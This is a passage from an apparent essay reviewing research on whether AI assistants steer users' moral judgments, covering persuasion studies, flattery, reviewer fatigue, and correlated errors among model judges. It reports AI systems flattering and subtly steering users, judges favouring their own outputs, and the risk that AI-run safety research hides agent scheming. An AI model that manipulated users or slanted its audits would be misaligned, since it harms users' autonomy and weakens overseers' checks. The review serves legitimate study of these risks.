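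The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, but none of distorted value judgments. This is weak reassurance, because their method could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation, for example by saying that she should have trusted her intuition. If the assistant taught Ruth to hear duty as guilt and she was grateful for it, the method would miss her case. It also examines each conversation on its own, so it could not detect a slow change over a year of evening conversations.

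The researchers classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talk about cannot explain the whole increase. But the people who send in ratings may have changed. Users may also have had fewer simple failures to report as models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

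Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings were below average where the classifier found actual distortion of values or actions, partly because expressions of regret helped identify those conversations. The rating for actual value distortion deserves especially little weight, since the researchers say they had no confirmed example to check that classifier against. People who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

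The sceptic worried that training on users' approval would strengthen steering. *Who's in Charge?* includes a small test of this, with 360 invented conversations chosen because they were likely to lead the assistant to take over the user's judgment. The researchers generated 32 replies to each and used a preference model, which predicts the replies people will like, to choose among them. This neither raised nor lowered the share of bad replies by much, so training with this preference model would not reliably remove the fault.

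### Claude as the judge of Claude

One Claude model screened the conversations, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the 110,233 that remained. Anthropic's models were therefore judging whether Anthropic's models were taking over people's judgment, so the measurement has the same structure as the regress of certifiers. If Claude tends to mistake sympathetic steering for good listening, it may steer users and then rate the conversation as harmless. Nothing in the study shows that Claude does this, and the researchers published their instructions so that others can repeat the work with a different model.

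To check Claude Opus 4.5's ratings, one human labeller rated 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Claude matched 74 percent of them exactly and came within one level of 96 percent. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement because each scale has only four levels, from none to severe. A classifier that always answered "mild" would come within one level of every label except "severe".

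In the check, Claude's labels largely matched one person's, but that person may miss the same things Claude does. A better check would compare Claude's labels with those of several people from outside the company and with those of a rival's model.

### Fourteen minutes with an AI persuader

Experiments can establish that an AI changed someone's mind, whereas a study of Claude transcripts can't, because people who want reassurance may go looking for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

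The AI models moved people about 13 points further than the neutral chat did. Ordinary members of the public moved people 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. Most of the debaters then had about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had outperformed them and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they moved people 9.7 points, but the improvement could easily be due to chance. Among people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48 percent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it.

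In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of these people rated the proposals again. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and were invited to donate some of it to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

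These results concern stated attitudes and one small act of giving, and part of the change in attitudes was probably a change in factual belief. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade by giving information, and the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far people's attitudes moved. Someone who supports a policy only because an AI told her it would save money may stop supporting it if she learns that it would cost more. Researchers could test this by correcting the false claims afterwards and seeing whether support fell.

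The fading supports the case for self-correction, but each person discussed a given proposal for only a few minutes, while Ruth returned to the same subject for a year. If each weekly conversation added just one point, and influence faded by the same proportion each week, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, the effects would add up to about 21 points after a year. The real total would probably be lower, since an argument rarely moves anyone as much the twentieth time as the first. But the fading of one conversation's effect doesn't show that the effects of a hundred would fade too. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on repeated conversations.

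### Changing a moral verdict

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to Ruth's in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

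Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating in the leniency cases fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 just after it and 6.8 at the return visit. Only 26 of them had strictness cases, where the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings in the neutral cases fell by 0.2 over the same period. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the two later ratings were not statistically significant.

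The paper's title claims more than the experiment shows. A participant who cares about fairness as much as before might still judge the manager less harshly because the chatbot suggested that the relative had had a difficult year. Participants also showed no consistent change in how severely they would punish the wrongdoers.

The design has another weakness. People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time, even if nobody talks to them, and the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to move anyway. The neutral cases are a poor check on this drift because their ratings averaged near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled it out, but choosing the direction of each push by coin toss would have avoided the problem.

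*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports a similar influence on moral inclinations in two preregistered, randomized experiments. It did not examine whether some people are easier to influence than others. That matters for Ruth because she talked to her assistant when she was exhausted, and the effect on people like her could be large even if the average effect is small.

### Flattery and borrowed sentences

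In these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people, but if Ruth's assistant steered her, it probably did so by agreeing with her. *Who's in Charge?* cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that people became less willing to repair a personal conflict after talking with a flattering model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that people also prefer flattering models and trust them more. If Ruth complained every night about her brother, an assistant that always took her side might have made her less inclined to ask him for help. The care home would then look like her only option. This would change what she intended to do about one quarrel, but it could lead to a decision she then had to justify to herself.

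An assistant can also influence people by writing for them. *Who's in Charge?* describes a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people expressed different opinions after writing with a language model that favoured one side. Text written with such help may not reflect the writer's views, but the process could change those views too. To find out how, Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Reading the AI's suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of the work, replacing thinking up ideas and wording them. The writers didn't notice the influence and felt in full control, because they could always edit the text.

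If Ruth let the assistant draft her emails to her brother, she could have changed any sentence, but she would have spent more time approving its reasons for the care home and less time looking for her own. The emails might also have misled her brother about her. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that AI help made writers seem more politically extreme and less open to changing their views. Writers disliked these distortions more than others, such as seeming clearer than they were. An ethics panel that read Ruth's emails could therefore conclude that she had made up her mind in May, although she was still torn then.

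### Do people notice, and does a warning help?

Bhat's interviews are direct evidence that people can miss an AI's influence, but there were only 19 of them. The larger experiments provide less evidence of this. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the persuasion because they found both chatbots equally likable and convincing. This inference is weak, since a person can notice that a friend is trying to persuade her and still like him just as much. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and did not ask them to guess.

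They did find that people were bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05, where 0 means no relation) with whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". People were also as likely to feel that they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. These results suggest that dishonest influence often feels the same as honest argument, contrary to what a defender of self-correction might hope.

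It matters whether Ruth can tell afterwards how far she has moved, and why. Researchers could measure this by asking people to recall their original rating. Someone who moved from 40 to 60 but remembers starting at 58 has missed nearly all of the change, and would see nothing to correct even if their judgment was otherwise good.

Warnings have had disappointing results so far. Hackenburg and colleagues point to research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after an explicit warning. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports a test in which 499 writers read disclaimers about how AI changes the way they come across. The test measured whether they would still prefer the AI's paragraph,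 so it cannot show whether a warning protects a writer's opinions.

These failures are weaker evidence against self-correction than they may seem. Labeling a message as machine-written gives the reader no reason to think the message misled her. Vavova's imaginary email about subliminal cues gave a much more specific reason for doubt. If Ruth were warned that her assistant praises people for calling duty "guilt", she would know what to look for in her transcripts. Researchers would learn more about self-correction by testing warnings of that kind.

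Slowing the AI down did reduce its effect. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to about 55 words per reply and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, roughly matching the human debaters. Without these limits, the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly. The limits reduced their effect by 4.2 points, leaving them no more persuasive than the coached debaters. People may have used the extra time to think of objections, or they may have changed their views less because they read only about 12 claims instead of 37. Either way, a company could slow its assistant's replies on questions like Ruth's without first deciding what a daughter owes her parents.

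### Reviewers who stop checking

The hospital ethics panel could judge Ruth's case poorly even if it doesn't share her new values, because it may not look closely enough. In an August 2026 position paper that reports no new experiments, Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence on this from people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The paper discusses what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its human supervisors get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in.

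People often accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, according to studies that Mitchell and colleagues review. They are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Users who must approve one request after another stop reading them closely. Some people take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced programmers assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers who train later systems on such approvals may teach those systems to repeat the errors reviewers missed.

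Most of these studies concern factual errors and computer code, so applying them to judgments about values is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Suppose an assistant summarises Ruth's file for the panel and describes a year of patient, supportive conversation. The members might recognise steering if they read the transcripts from March, but the summary gives them no reason to, and by their eightieth file of the year they may not open any transcripts.

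This supports the sceptic's doubts about panels, but not the claim that influence has reached the abilities their members would use to look for it. Members who have stopped looking can start again, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding pauses that make them think. The hospital could also hide a few transcripts of known steering among the ordinary files and count how many the members catch. If they miss most of them when working normally but catch them when told to read carefully, the problem is inattention, but if they still miss them, it is more serious.

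*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a longer-term worry, a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have good reason to. The gap can grow because most uses go well and serious failures are too rare to make people cautious. Ruth's assistant may have been right for months about her father's tablets and the rules on care allowances. She might then trust it equally about what she owed him, even though no later event would prove it wrong. The paper is a perspective and doesn't estimate how common calibration debt is.

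### What would settle the dispute

The evidence so far supports a modest version of the sceptic's case. An AI can shift people's stated opinions within minutes, further than champion debaters can, and people are poor at noticing when it misinforms them. They also tend to like conversations in which they hand over their judgment, so their approval is weak evidence that the process was fair. But no experiment here shows that AI has changed the standards by which people judge influence. The sceptic needs evidence of that change to argue that Ruth's family couldn't detect steering if they tried.

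About six-sevenths of the effect on attitudes had gone within months, and heavy delegation of moral judgment is rare. Defenders of self-correction can cite both findings, but the fading doesn't show that people corrected themselves. They may have moved back toward their earlier views because they forgot the AI's arguments, without deciding that the arguments were bad. Ruth had little chance to forget, since she heard them again most evenings.

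A year-long experiment could separate the two views. It would need a question of value to which either answer is reasonable, such as whether to give to people in one's own town or to strangers abroad who need the money more. Volunteers would consent in advance to using an assistant that might be slanted. The researchers would randomly assign each volunteer an assistant that leans gently towards local giving, one that leans gently towards giving abroad, or one that argues both sides equally well.

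At the start and end of the year, participants would divide a real donation between the two kinds of cause. They would also sort transcripts of other people's conversations into steered and honest ones. The researchers would know the right answers because they had written those assistants' instructions. At the end, participants would try to recall how they had divided the first donation. Then everyone would receive their own transcripts, the strongest case for each side, and a message saying that two-thirds of the assistants had been slanted. Three months later, they would divide one last donation without an assistant.

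| Measurement | If the sceptic is right | If self-correction works |
|---|---|---|
| Donations after a year | The two slanted groups have moved far apart | They have moved apart a little, or a lot in a way that they can later undo |
| Memory of the first donation | People think they gave much as they do now | People know that they have changed |
| Sorting the transcripts | The slanted groups have become worse at recognising steering | They are as good at it as the even-handed group |
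| Last donation | The gap between the slanted groups remains | The gap has mostly closed |

The last donation is the most important test. People would have been assigned their assistants at random, and by then everyone would have read the same arguments. If the two slanted groups still gave differently, the merits of local and foreign giving could not explain the difference. The sorting task should include conversations about other subjects, such as family or work, because people who had become worse at recognising steering only in conversations about charity could still use the rest of their judgment to repair the damage.

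The experiment would also measure how often steered people endorse their new values, which the panel could otherwise only guess. If donations varied between people with a standard deviation of 25 points out of 100, the researchers would need about 270 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6 points. To detect a gap as small as the 1.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found months later, they would need about 2,700. An ethics committee would have to approve changing people's values to test whether the change can be reversed, which is easier to defend for a question about charity than for one about ageing parents.

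## Evidence on whether different judges go wrong together

Even if such an experiment showed that assistants make people worse at recognising steering, the hospital could still protect Ruth by asking several people, provided their assistants had misled them in different ways. Second opinions, like anchors and audits, help only if the judges' errors are at least partly independent. Most studies have measured this independence in language models acting as judges, so applying the results to people who share an assistant requires a further inference.

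### How many opinions a panel is worth

Suppose n judges each score how freely Ruth changed her mind, from 0 to 10, and the panel takes the average. Each judge's errors have variance σ², which measures how widely they scatter. Any two judges' errors have correlation r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always move together. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

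For independent judges r is 0, and this is just σ² / n. So the average of n correlated judges is as precise as the average of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, and a hundred count as 1.98. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1 / r, so no number of such judges counts as more than 2. At this correlation, half the variance of each judge's errors comes from something they all share. Averaging cancels the other half and leaves the shared half untouched.

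The formula accounts only for how the judges' errors vary from case to case. Suppose all the judges have learned from their assistants to mistake courtesy for fairness, and score every case two points too high. The panel's average will be two points too high however many judges it has. This constant error doesn't raise r either, so ten judges could have uncorrelated errors, count as ten independent judges, and still score everyone too high. To find such a bias, the hospital needs cases where it already knows the correct score.

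The correlation between panel members' errors also depends on the type of case. Their errors might be independent in cases about lies but correlated in cases about slow steering, and an average over all cases would not show this difference.

### Models from different developers

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The nine models counted as about 2.2 independent judges.

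The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0 percent of the items, barely better than the best single model at 71.8 percent. In a simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses reached about 94 percent. The models all agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those, compared with about 0.02 percent if they had been independent. Part of the problem was a shared bias toward answering "contradiction", which made up about half of the wrong answers on the 51 items that all nine got wrong.

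In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied models that pick the better of two answers. They tested weaker open models, which anyone can download, and recent commercial ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) gives figures for a panel of 21 judge configurations that checked product labels for online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | They count as | Ceiling for similar judges |
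|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers | 9 | 0.391 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Five open models, each with two sets of instructions | 10 | 0.206 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Product-label judges | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Choosing models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. In Kohli's main test, the correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for other pairs, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between commercial models from different companies as among Google's own. The gap was larger for the product-label judges, with a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

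More accurate models seem to share more of their errors. The three commercial models in the table were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 earlier models and found the same pattern, even after allowing for shared developers and designs.

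Some of this may be an illusion, because when several accurate models all disagree with the answer key, the key may be wrong. Suppose two judges choose between two answers and err independently on 5 percent of items, but 2 percent of the key's answers are wrong. Each judge will appear to err on about 7 percent of items, and their apparent errors will correlate at 0.25. Hossain and colleagues added random mistakes to the key and found little effect on the ten weaker judges, but mistakes in the key distort the results more for accurate judges because they make fewer errors of their own.

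Two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong may still choose different wrong options. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, Kim and colleagues found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87 percent for the models that failed a question. A vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of those legal questions right, less than the best model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that some wrong options attract nearly every model, so shared answers partly reflect the question. This affects how we explain shared errors, but a majority vote is still wrong when most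 models choose the same wrong option.

People aren't independent judges either. Kohli estimates that ten of the people who labelled the sentences would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. This implies a correlation between their errors of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same tasks. The comparison understates how often people err together, because a mistake that most of them made would count as the right answer. The hospital would want to know whether using the same assistant moves people's correlation towards that of the models, but none of these studies tested this.

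Mixing strong and weak models increased independence much more than mixing companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between commercial and open models. Six commercial judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding five open models raised this to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, while the three commercial models in the table reached 93.3 percent on their own. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3 to 68.0 percent. Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number of judges therefore doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

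### Models that judge their own work

An auditor might use the model behind Ruth's assistant to read the assistant's transcripts. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of arrangement in medicine. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. A model might rank its own answer first because it is the best, so the study compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the average ranking from the other seven. If a model ranks its own answer third and the others rank it fifth on average, the bias is two places.

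All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a subset of questions, showing the models who had written each answer reduced the average from 1.24 to 1.15, so hiding the names did not remove the bias. Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking the rankings against doctors' opinions, so we don't know which rankings were closer to the truth.

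Related models are also poor auditors of each other. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much a judge favours a model trained on text from the judge or from a related model. The average bias score was 23.6 percent when the judge had written the text, 8.9 percent when a closely related model had, and 2.8 percent when a more distantly related one had. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. So an auditor who buys a judging tool from a rival company should still ask which models' output it was trained on and how similar its mistakes are to the assistant's.

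Some apparent favouritism arises because a model that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by comparing how often a judge preferred its own worse answer with how often it preferred another model's equally bad answer to the same question. On one reading test, a Llama model preferred its own worse answer about 35 percent of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it preferred another model's. With this control, about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. An auditor can address favouritism by using a different judge, but needs a more capable one if the judge can't tell which answers are good.

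Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked models to judge selections instead of written text, so style could not reveal who had made them. Self-preference disappeared when the selections had no labels. This suggests that the medical judges may have been responding to a familiar style. A year of transcripts would contain a lot of text in the assistant's style.

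### Do model judges agree with people?

The hospital might worry less about how similar model judges are to one another if those judges usually agreed with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies in which model judges agreed with experts between 66 and 96 percent of the time, with a median of 83 percent. These figures depend heavily on what counts as agreement. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51 percent of the time.

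*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that the three best models matched the majority human verdict on moral questions in 88 to 89 percent of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another. The leading models agreed with each other slightly more often, in 91 percent of cases, and tended to base their verdicts on different grounds from people. Judges who agree for different reasons may disagree on an unfamiliar case like Ruth's.

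Agreement also varies with the quality being judged. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and model judges rated the same samples of AI behaviour. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. An auditor of Ruth's assistant would be looking for something like too much deference to a tired user. The low correlation may partly reflect disagreement among the human raters, but it gives little support for letting a model judge deference.

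### Ten papers that count as one

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that correlated errors could make people overconfident that AI is safe. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next generation of agents is scheming. In their example, the agents write ten papers that each give some evidence that the next generation isn't scheming, but all ten rest on the same assumption about how agents work.

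Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of scheming start out even and each of ten papers halves them. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in a thousand. If together they provide only as much evidence as one paper, the chance is still one in three. Treating the papers as independent could therefore make the overall assessment wrong by a factor of more than 300, even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

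Agents that share weights, data and training methods are likely to share assumptions, and human reviewers share biases too. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, so a pairwise measure such as r would miss the dependence. In many sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but nobody can safely release a dangerous agent to check an assessment of it.

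Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they do not measure how strongly the errors of AI researchers correlate. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to Ruth's hospital. If ten studies found that her assistant doesn't steer people, the panel should ask whether the same model labelled the transcripts in all ten.

### Who already relies on the same systems?

Whether institutions make the same errors depends on how they use AI. A clerk who uses a model to find a document relies less on its judgment than a judge who asks it which side has the better case.

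*From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a random-sample survey of US federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60 percent used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 30 percent used one for legal research. Research affects which arguments a judge sees but leaves the decision to the judge, so it lies somewhere between clerical work and judgment. These figures don't show how many judges use the same tool, and even different tools may run on the same model.

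There is less evidence that AI changes verdicts. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on criminal courts, concludes that advisory tools have changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. But the review focuses on risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again, and a judge can ignore a score more easily than a fluent argument.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives. This use is clerical, although a search tool can affect what people read. The US Senate notice that suggested Copilot for talking points and briefing material went further, because drafting an argument involves deciding what to say. Different federal agencies can also use the same OpenAI models, but access doesn't show how often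 officials rely on them for a decision.

The clearest case of judges relying on the same AI models is among people who evaluate AI. Ansari and colleagues cite a review of medical AI tests that found OpenAI's models were most often used as judges. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that many used language models as stand-ins for people. If those models all fail to recognize sympathetic steering, this could affect both the assistants that developers build and the tests they use to check them.

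Kim and colleagues simulated hiring at 20 firms, each of which ranked the same applicants and interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were errors. But an applicant whom one firm's model underrated could not count on another firm's model to rate them accurately.

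### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's check

Programmers have faced a similar regress of trust and found a way to contain it. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a computer runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with two hidden tricks. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret way in. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it put both tricks into the new compiler. Nobody could find the fault by reading the source code, because the source code was clean, and recompiling it with the same compiler reproduced the fault. Any tool for inspecting the machine code had also been produced by a compiler.

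David Wheeler set out a check in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It requires a second compiler, made independently of the first.

1. The second compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler whose machine code looks different from the suspect's, but which should behave in the same way.
2. The new compiler translates the same source code again.
3. The programmer compares the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler, which its makers produced by having it translate its own source code.

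Two compilers that behave identically will produce identical output from the same input, as long as nothing in the process is random. The two files therefore match exactly if the suspect compiler is clean and differ if it contains Thompson's tricks, unless the second compiler contains matching tricks. The check still works if the second compiler has other faults, as long as it translates this source code correctly. Wheeler tried the check on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and on a small compiler containing a deliberate trick, and it exposed the trick.

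This doesn't end the regress completely, because someone could have corrupted both compilers. But the corruptions would have to match, and a programmer can repeat the check with a third compiler. Passing the check shows only that the machine code agrees with the source code, so people still have to read the source code and decide whether they want what it does.

Values have no exact output to compare. Ruth's best friend and a panel member could both judge honestly and still reach different verdicts, so disagreement doesn't show that either judge is corrupted. If they agree, they may have picked up the same idea. Ruth also has no equivalent of source code, a text that states what she should care about in December if the year went fairly. Nobody can rerun the year with a second assistant, and even if someone could, the correlations between models suggest that another company's assistant might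 be a much less independent check than another group's compiler.

Some parts of an audit have exact outputs, though. If the company kept a digital fingerprint of the model that talked to Ruth, an auditor could check that the model it handed over was the same one. If two teams agreed on what counts as a warm reply, they could count the assistant's warm replies with separately written software and should get the same number. Wheeler's idea is useful for these questions, but it can't settle whether the warmth was unfair.

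### What a more varied panel can buy

Replacing judges can help more than adding them. Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7 independent judges, and adding five more of the same kind raises this only to 1.8. If the hospital instead replaced the first five with people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2, they would count as 2.8.

Less correlated errors also help in single cases. Suppose each of two panel members wrongly approves one steered change in five. If their errors are independent, both will approve such a change 4 percent of the time. That rises to about 7 percent with a correlation of 0.2 and to 12 percent with a correlation of 0.5.

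To make the members' errors less correlated, the hospital could look for people who use different assistants or none, and avoid giving them all the same AI summary. If people pick up the errors of the models they use, adding someone who uses a different company's assistant may help little. Someone who has spent years helping people leave sects might help more, because that person learned about undue influence from other sources.

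The hospital wants people who judge well and make mistakes on different cases. Independence alone is not enough, because a member who decided by tossing a coin would make errors unrelated to anyone else's but would be useless. The hospital can only identify the people it wants by using cases where it knows the answer.

A varied panel will also disagree more often, which is useful. If the friend and the panel differ over the conversations from March, someone has a reason to read the transcripts. But variety can't remove a bias that everyone shares. If people of every background had come to think that sympathetic pressure is harmless, even the most varied panel would approve Ruth's change unanimously.
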